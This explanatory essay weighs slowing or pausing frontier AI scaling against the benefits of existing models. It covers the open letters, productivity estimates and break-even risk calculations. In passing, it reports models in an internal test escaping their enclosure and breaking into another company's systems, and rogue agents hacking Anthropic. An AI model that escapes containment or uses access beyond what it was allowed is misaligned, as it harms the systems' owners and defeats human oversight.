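# Slowing or pausing frontier AI scaling: the case from the benefits of existing systems, and whether the public would support it

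## What a pause or slowdown of AI scaling means, and who has called for one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models. They make each generation more capable largely by scaling, which means training it with more computing power (compute), data and money. A pause halts the training of models more capable than the existing ones, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. A slowdown, which many people now call pacing, is a deliberate reduction in how fast new capabilities arrive, without a halt.

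Most calls to pause or slow AI scaling are based on its dangers, but there is also a case based on the benefits of existing models. These models already do a good deal of useful work, and people are still learning what to do with them. The argument is that society could slow or stop the training of larger models and keep getting better off in the meantime. This depends on the technical difference between training a model and running it.

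### Training a model and running one

A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers, which needs less compute than pre-training but much more labour.

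Training produces a fixed set of weights. Running the model, called inference, means using those weights to compute an answer to a question. A company can keep doing this for as long as it has chips and electricity, whether or not it is training a successor, so a scaling pause does not remove any product already in use.

Scaling works because more compute lets developers train larger models on larger datasets, and models trained that way do better across a wide range of tasks. Compute for the biggest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while researchers have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Together, these trends have increased developers' effective training compute roughly ten- to thirtyfold a year. In early 2026 a frontier run cost about $500 million in compute alone, and projections for the next generation ranged from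 $1 billion to $10 billion. Overall performance improves fairly steadily, but particular skills can appear abruptly, and researchers cannot reliably predict when. People who worry about what a larger model might be able to do therefore tend to want a say before it is trained, not only before it is released.

The line between training and running a model has blurred. Since the start of 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. Developers also add software, called scaffolding, that lets models use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. These methods can make a model more useful even after its developers stop training it, so anyone who proposes a pause has to decide how much of this to allow. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a forum post by Charlie_Guthmann (2026), outlines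 a permissive version in which the weights of the best current models become public and any team may use perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year to adapt them. Looser rules would preserve more of the benefit but make the arrangement less of a pause.

### Four proposals that get mixed up

The mildest proposal is a slowdown, also called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built in a given jurisdiction. Some supporters mean something milder still. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. He expects AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and wants to moderate the acceleration that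 would follow. The researcher Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back of it.

A pause on training above a threshold goes further. The best-known example is Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking for a stop of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a week later, suggested total training compute as a workable proxy for power and stated that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. The AI Futures Project describes a newer design, meant as a stopgap, in which the government would order companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside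 customers and leave the rest idle if they could not use it that way. Customers might then have more chips available to them than before.

A prohibition on superintelligence differs from a pause or slowdown because it bans a level of capability. Its supporters define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Companies could still train larger models as long as the models stay below that level. How much further they could scale depends on how close that level is and whether anyone can tell in advance which training run would reach it.

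Withdrawing deployed systems is the only one of the four that takes away something people already have. Anthropic did this in mid-2026, when it suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored access (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). None of the three public appeals described below calls for a withdrawal. People who think "pause AI" means shutting down ChatGPT may well oppose it for reasons that don't apply to a training pause.

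### The argument in five premises

Supporters of a pause tend to make the following claims separately. Put in order, they form an argument:

1. Existing models already deliver large benefits.
2. Those benefits would keep growing without larger models, as people adopt, adapt and build on the ones they have.
3. Further scaling adds risk faster than it adds benefit.
4. A public that understood this would support a pause.
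5. People would live with a pause once it came.

If all five hold, a society could slow or pause scaling at a tolerable price and with its citizens' consent.

The claims about existing benefits are not enough on their own to justify a pause. Someone can accept that today's models do a great deal of good, and that this good will spread for years (economists call this diffusion), and still oppose a pause because better models might do far more. The good those better models would have done during the delay is the forgone benefit. Only the claim that risks will outpace benefits answers this objection, and nobody has yet observed either the risks or the benefits because the models don't exist.

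Some people who want a pause don't base their case on the benefits of existing systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. Soares points out that if engineers disagreed in that way about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed at once. For someone with that view, useful chatbots would make a pause easier to bear but are hardly a reason for one.

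The benefits argument is aimed at people who are less sure. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, sorts the objections to a pause into three: coordinating one is too hard, AI's potential is too great to put off, and its potential is too small for anyone to need a pause. The benefits of existing models are a response to the second objection. They also have some force against the third, since people who expect little from AI would, by their own reasoning, lose little if larger models came late. They don't solve the coordination problem, because companies and countries could all agree that current models are good enough for now and still race, each afraid that the others will not stop.

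The last two premises are predictions about people, and one could be true while the other is false. People give up nothing by agreeing with a pause when asked, but they might find it hard to do without a better medical assistant or coding tool, or to watch another country get one.

### From an "AI summer" to "Pacing the Frontier"

The benefits argument appeared in a letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 March 2023 and 31,810 people have signed. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors, with a government moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers would meanwhile work on making existing systems more accurate, safe and trustworthy. The letter argued that, having built powerful AI, "we can now enjoy an 'AI summer' in which we reap the rewards",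 while developers shape the technology for everyone's good and society gets time to adjust. It called for a long AI summer rather than rushing ahead unprepared.

The institute listed human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as precedents for stopping. In its answers to questions, it added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The institute asserted that there could be an AI summer without estimating how much good GPT-4 could do, or for how long. That was a fairly modest claim for a minimum pause of six months, but it would have been much bolder for an indefinite stop. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which makes it easier to argue that they are enough, but a long halt in 2023 would have delayed them.

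No company paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Some who now favour slowing down, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, still think 2023 was too early. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them.

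The institute followed up with a one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

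Signatories disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, collects these remarks along with several that appeal to AI's benefits. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence to get the most from AI. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and wanted powerful tools that help cure diseases to be developed rapidly.

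That claim differs somewhat from the one about an AI summer. Moore wants new tools built quickly, as long as they are controllable and stop short of general superhuman ability, whereas the 2023 letter said society could do well for a while with the systems it had. A person can believe that superintelligence is unnecessary and also think that today's models are nowhere near good enough.

The third appeal came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI firms published "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog thezvi, reproduces the full text. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later and more than 1,300 by September, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.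 Senior people were heavily over-represented among the signatories, who included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that a campaign previously backed by sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres now had supporters at the top of the industry. Days before the letter appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their enclosure and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Alarm at the break-in added to the calls for a slowdown.

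The employees asked for less than many headlines implied. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the option exists if the world needs it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories' individual views varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Soares, an outsider, thought the wording understated the danger. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the opposite complaint on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, calling the rival labs' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as reported in The Next Web's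 *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The employees' letter does not say that existing models are enough. Its signatories mostly assume that AI will keep spreading and improving. Eth thinks nearly all of them want better chatbots, better AI doctors and more science, but not superintelligence in 2027. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people who build these systems fear a sudden acceleration, but it does little to show that they would be content with existing ones.

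Others have since asked for more. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause development, and quoted their earlier promises to stop if the risks became too great. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the danger had become high enough to justify one lab stopping alone, and that this would make it easier for the rest to follow.

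No binding pause exists. Anthropic has paused some of its own AI training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, 2026), but it did so voluntarily and can reverse the decision. In August, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond pointed out that no US law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI systems improve their own successors indefinitely and then releasing the result. In September, the lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state AI safety laws published a joint appeal asking the companies to agree on a pacing arrangement among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

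## How much benefit existing AI models could still deliver without larger successors

The benefits argument depends on how much existing models could still add. In September 2026 Charlie Guthmann asked how much benefit society would lose each year if companies stopped training new frontier models. Under his permissive rules, people could still fine-tune the best current models (train them a little further on chosen examples), build better tools around them, run them more cheaply and redesign companies to suit them. He asked about the effect on both economic growth and what AI can do, over one year, five years and longer.

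### Where further gains would come from

The simplest way for a fixed model to do more good is for more people to use it. Estimates of current use vary widely. The US Census Bureau found that roughly 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, attributes most of the gap to the samples. The Census Bureau surveys a representative 200,000 firms, hardly any of them large, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly big corporations. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, 69% said their business used AI.

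Gallup found that half of American workers had tried AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at typical US firms, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. A firm can go from occasional to daily use without anyone training a new model.

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. American factories finished switching to electric power only in the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of that decade, but the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years later. AI adoption may therefore be far from complete. However, these are imperfect precedents for a pause, because motors and computers kept improving throughout, and many of the firms that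 delayed were probably waiting for a better or cheaper machine.

Users can also get more out of a model they already have. Anthropic examined how often its model Claude succeeded at tasks that would take a person different amounts of time. When a company's software sent Claude a single request and accepted the first response, the success rate fell to half at tasks of about 3.5 hours. In conversations, where users can correct mistakes along the way, the trend line reached half at about 19 hours. The true gap is probably smaller, since the longer figure is an extrapolation and people tend not to bring Claude tasks they expect it to fail. But the difference comes from how people used the models and what they used them for, not from a new generation of models.

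Experience seems to matter too. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of Claude use in February, and The Decoder reported that early adopters with technically demanding work got the most out of the model. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much time AI saves on the work it suits. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff do work that suits AI unusually well, much of it programming, so ordinary workers could not close the whole gap by practising.

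Even developers know only roughly what their models can do. They replace each one within about a year, so it is rarely worth spending months getting more out of an old model. The last models that researchers explored thoroughly were probably the BERT family of 2018, which thousands of people spent years adapting to new tasks. During a pause, today's models would get the same attention, and nobody can say with confidence how much more they would turn out to be capable of. Some possible results would disappoint supporters of a pause. If existing models turned out to be able to automate most AI research, the pause would have failed to contain the danger, even though it preserved the benefits.

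Specialised training can also make existing models more useful. A hospital group could train a general model on its own records, or a law firm on its contracts, and get a specialised model without anyone building a larger one. Guthmann's yearly compute allowance would be worth about $5 million per team at early-2026 costs, enough for extensive specialised training. But a thousand such teams would together use ten times the compute of the original run, and the public models might improve quite a lot if the teams shared their results.

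Running costs would fall as well. In 2007 a $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second, and by 2024 a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion, about fifty times as many. Engineers also save money in software by storing a model's weights less precisely, removing parts that contribute little, and reusing earlier computations. Baily and colleagues think lower running costs matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, because cost is what limits their adoption. If agents were cheaper to run, firms could use them for a lot of work that isn't worth the money today.

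The slowest gains, and historically the largest, come when firms reorganise around a new technology. Anthropic is an early example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. A new limit was the time needed to read the agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all, so many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead. Because Anthropic's staff were getting better models over the same period, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reorganising. Most firms would also find reorganising harder. Companies that had been digital from the start were the main adopters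 of earlier kinds of AI, because they had less to change.

All of these gains could grow for many years, but they would eventually approach a ceiling. Baily and colleagues distinguish a one-off innovation, which raises productivity growth only while it spreads, from a general purpose technology such as electricity or computing. The effect of a general purpose technology lasts much longer because its core keeps improving, and each improvement leads to more new products and reorganisation. Freezing the models would stop that core from improving and make AI more like a one-off innovation.

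### Estimates of the total

The estimate closest to Guthmann's question is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate, for each one, how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had actually spent. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours, and Claude reckoned that it had cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to a government list of the tasks that make up each occupation and added up the savings across the economy:

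increase in productivity (in logarithms) = sum over all tasks of (share of the national wage bill) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast, and ln 5 is about 1.6. Savings of that size on tasks that make up 11% of wages would therefore raise productivity by about 19%. Tasks that never appeared in the conversations were counted as adding nothing.

Anthropic assumed that the whole US economy would adopt AI within ten years for the tasks it had observed, and that neither the models nor people's skill in using them would improve. On those assumptions, AI would add 1.8% a year to labour productivity, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. After a decade, workers would produce about 19.5% more per hour than they otherwise would. If the annual effect were half as large, the gain would be 9.4%.

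The weakest part of this evidence is that Claude estimated its own usefulness. Anthropic checked it against 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, and Claude's estimates were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own (a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50). But that test covers only how long work takes people without AI, not how much time users spent checking and repairing Claude's work after they closed the chat. Controlled trials have generally found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in some cases AI slowed people down.

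In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate to deal with two of these problems. It first discounted the time savings by how often Claude succeeded. Then it allowed for bottlenecks using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1, the original result holds. Below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

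| Assumptions | Extra productivity growth, points per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.8 | 19.5% |
| Allowing for failures, chat conversations | 1.2 | 12.7% |
| Allowing for failures, requests from companies' software | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| Failures and bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5), chat | 0.8 | 8.3% |
| Failures and bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5), software | 0.6 | 6.2% |

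The estimates should clearly be corrected for failures, and to some extent for bottlenecks, though nobody knows the true elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no discount for failures, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points a year, because workers shift towards whatever AI does best. All these figures describe the models of 2025, and Anthropic's sample predates Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A pause that began now would leave much more capable systems in use, so the estimates in the lower rows may well be too pessimistic.

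A model from the research organisation RAND produces a much smaller estimate for AI that only assists people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps humans but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems work on their own at least as well as people do, and companies can add more of them by buying compute.

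In both Tool World and Agent World, output depends on capital, labour and a stock of ideas that researchers add to. Ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, so steady growth requires ever more research effort. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the human population still limits the number of researchers. Agents remove that limit because they count as additional workers and researchers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The simulated economy grew by 1.8% a year without AI, by 2.0% in Tool World and by an average of 5.8% in Agent World, where the median was 4.6%. By 2045, Tool World was only 3% richer than the economy without AI, while Agent World was on average 3.7 times as rich.

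Tool World leaves out most of what people now use AI for, so this result is less discouraging for the benefits argument than it looks. In Sytsma's equations, tools raise output only by helping researchers find ideas, so helping an accountant finish a report in half the time adds nothing. Anthropic counted time saved on everyday tasks but not faster science. The two estimates cover largely separate benefits, and existing models could deliver some of both.

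Neither world matches the models a pause would leave us with. Today's systems already work as agents for long stretches, which Tool World rules out, but unlike the AI in Agent World, they can't take over every job. Agent World is also an upper bound, since Sytsma assumes developers solve the safety problems and nothing disrupts the transition.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, doubts that even much better AI would raise growth quickly. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Today's desktop computers are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the growth rate has hardly changed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to "weak links". Most production is a chain of steps, and the steps that have not been automated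 limit the output of the whole chain. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution again. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the economy's inputs free and unlimited, and call the elasticity σ. For σ below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

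Jones estimates that GDP would rise 19% if AI did all cognitive work, which he takes to be half of all inputs. That estimate corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. The elasticity is poorly known and changes the result this much, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any of these forecasts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built the underlying model from US data on past automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a projection of theirs in which output is just 4% higher by 2040, and attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links.

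Jones's argument counts both for and against a pause. Weak links would limit the gains from existing models, but they would also limit the gains from more capable ones, at least until AI could do nearly every step. GDP is also an incomplete measure of these gains. Jones points out that AI might improve people's wellbeing more through better health than through faster growth.

### Measured benefits by late 2026

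More than a billion people already find AI worth using. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Alphabet announced in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (PPC Land, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). User counts don't measure how much good the models do, and much of this use is free, so it barely registers in GDP.

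The official productivity figures are unremarkable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already adding 1.8 percentage points to the roughly 1.8% average since 2019, growth would have been closer to 3.6%. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that figure doesn't measure gains from using AI at work.

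US productivity picked up after 2022, and economists disagree about why. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the improvement began too early for generative AI to have caused it. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI explains little of the national gain, most of which came from a handful of industries. By contrast, Imas concluded in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that newly revised national data were beginning to show AI's effects. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also believed their firms had become more productive, though by more than the measured results supported.

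The evidence so far favours the sceptics. But weak national figures don't refute the claim that existing models could do much more, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and new technologies often take time and money before they produce gains. The weak figures do mean that the future benefits of a fixed model are mostly a forecast. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, finds it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that the models of 2024 could do, while Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford expects massive gains. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes both.

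Results in some fields are much more impressive. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of medical diagnosis that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, as a doctor does with a real patient. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

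The emergency cases are the better guide to ordinary practice, because the journal picks difficult cases. Many of the patients in the journal's cases would also see a specialist in real life, not a generalist. A simulated patient doesn't need to be examined or comforted, and the study measured correct diagnoses, not whether anyone got better. Microsoft was also testing its own product. Even so, a lead of more than thirty points on fairly typical cases suggests that an existing system could help many patients if hospitals learned to use it well, which they could do during a pause.

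### Whether a fixed model would be enough

A model that stays the same gradually goes out of date, because its weights contain nothing about events, laws or software that came after its training ended. Developers can give it a search tool or fine-tune it on newer material. Guthmann's rules allow both, so the problem is manageable with regular maintenance. Under a stricter pause that banned retraining, it would get worse every year.

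Abilities that the models lack are harder to work around. In Anthropic's data from late 2025, requests from companies' software succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of the time on tasks of five hours or more. Newer models can manage much longer tasks, but that doesn't help with work done away from a computer. Restaurants, construction, retail and hands-on health care contributed little to Anthropic's 1.8% because few of their tasks appeared in the conversations. A fixed model could transform those industries only if somebody put it in a robot.

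Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks that if the basic intelligence of AI stopped rising at its 2027 level, economic growth would still accelerate to "comfortably above 5%/year" as people adapted the technology to robotics and other uses. He was replying to Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who had argued that AI will eventually drive nearly all economic growth, so pausing it today would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Barnett was very sceptical of McCluskey's forecast and asked for his reasons.

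McCluskey replied that current AI is general enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour. He thought the remaining work was mostly ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. He predicted that robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, even if a pause began by 2027. Barnett was fairly confident that this would not happen by 2030, with or without a pause.

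McCluskey expects models frozen next year to produce growth above 5%, which would be extraordinary. Sytsma's model produces growth close to that only when autonomous agents can replace people throughout the economy. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), McCluskey explains why his view differs so much from Jones's. He expects robots to do general work about as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and thinks human labour will then stop being the weak link that limits growth. Jones expects some jobs to resist automation for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs matter for growth. Robots have so far done very little of this work, so Barnett's doubts seem better founded for the next few years, but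 models have improved at office work so quickly that it would be unwise to rule out McCluskey's forecast.

Part of their disagreement is about what a pause would forbid. McCluskey assumed that work on general-purpose robots would continue. Barnett pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which would also make robots more expensive to train, partly because developers generate much of the training data in simulations. If a pause covered only large general-purpose models and left robot makers enough chips, existing AI might still take on much physical work that it can't do now.

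## Weighing the benefits lost by waiting against the risk reduced

Whether to pause depends on how much benefit the next models would add and how much extra danger they would bring. Large benefits from existing models don't settle the question, because people can keep using those models whether or not companies train larger ones. But the more of the coming gains existing models can deliver by themselves, the less society loses by waiting for their successors.

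### The break-even condition

A pause is worth having when:

cut in the probability of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > forgone benefit + cost of the pause itself

The first term is how much the pause lowers the risk, not the size of the risk. A pause that left a 50% risk at 50% would achieve nothing, while one that cut a 2% risk to 1% might be well worthwhile. The last term covers enforcement, economic disruption and any new dangers the pause creates.

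Counting deaths gives a rough sense of the tradeoff. About 170,000 people die every day, according to philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. If the next models would prevent half of those deaths as soon as they came out, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year pause would result in 31 million more deaths, or 0.38% of everyone alive. If all lives count equally and the pause does no other harm, it is worth it if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.38 percentage points.

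Apart from the death rate, all the inputs are assumptions, and changing them moves the answer a long way:

| Assumptions about a one-year pause | Break-even cut in the risk of everyone dying |
|---|---|
| Next models would prevent half of deaths | 0.38 points (1 in 260) |
| They would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.076 points (1 in 1,300) |
| They would prevent a hundredth of deaths | 0.0076 points (1 in 13,000) |
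| Half of deaths, counting years of life instead of lives | 0.14 points (1 in 700) |
| Half of deaths, counting ten future people for each person now alive | 0.035 points (1 in 2,900) |

Most people who die in a given year are old, so the fourth row assumes that a cure would give each of them 15 more years, while the average person alive today has about 40 left. But if the next models also stopped ageing, someone who died during the pause would lose centuries of life, just as a victim of the catastrophe would, and the figure would return to about 0.38.

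Counting future generations lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a pause, because a year's delay hardly affects people born centuries from now, whereas extinction would mean they never existed. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss in the same sense as a death. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million lives. By that estimate, a pause that led to 31 million deaths would need to cut the risk by less than a third of a millionth of a percentage point to break even.

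The same calculation can include lost income. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, a pause that cost each American $1,000 would have to cut the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points to justify the expense. Jones also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, slightly below the first figure in the table.

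Estimates of the risk vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites 75% from the AI Futures Project for development at full speed, 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. If the risk is 5%, a one-year pause that removed a tenth of it would clear every threshold in the table. If the risk is 1%, the same proportional cut would fall short of the first threshold but be enough if the next models prevented only a tenth of deaths.

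These thresholds are low, so a short pause looks worthwhile for anyone who accepts the researchers' estimates and expects a year of safety work to reduce the risk noticeably. The second belief is harder to check because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

A longer pause must reduce the risk by more to make up for the benefits lost. On the half-of-deaths assumption, a ten-year pause would have to reduce it by about 3.8 percentage points, and the later years might well achieve less than the first. Some supporters still think a short pause would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that five years might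 reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits separately for each length of pause.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with economic growth instead of lives saved. In his first model, every year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but also carries some chance of ending humanity. It is worth continuing for another year as long as:

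yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

A year of life in the United States is valued at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show how sharply the answer can change within the range that experts consider plausible.

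As people get richer, they value an extra year of life more and extra money less, so eventually the gains from further AI development no longer justify the risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it is then best to continue for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling as consumption rises. At the same yearly risk, society should then stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

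Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single choice between adopting advanced AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
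|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing people can get from consumption. Halving the death rate raises it much more, since the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life. The economic argument against a pause is therefore much weaker than the medical one. Someone who expects the next models mainly to make people richer has little reason to accept more than a few percent of extra risk for them.

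Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones puts much more weight on later generations, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% with γ at 2 and 0.9% with γ at 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. This second result is weak evidence against a pause, because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. After a pause of a few years, nearly all those later generations would still have the longer lives.

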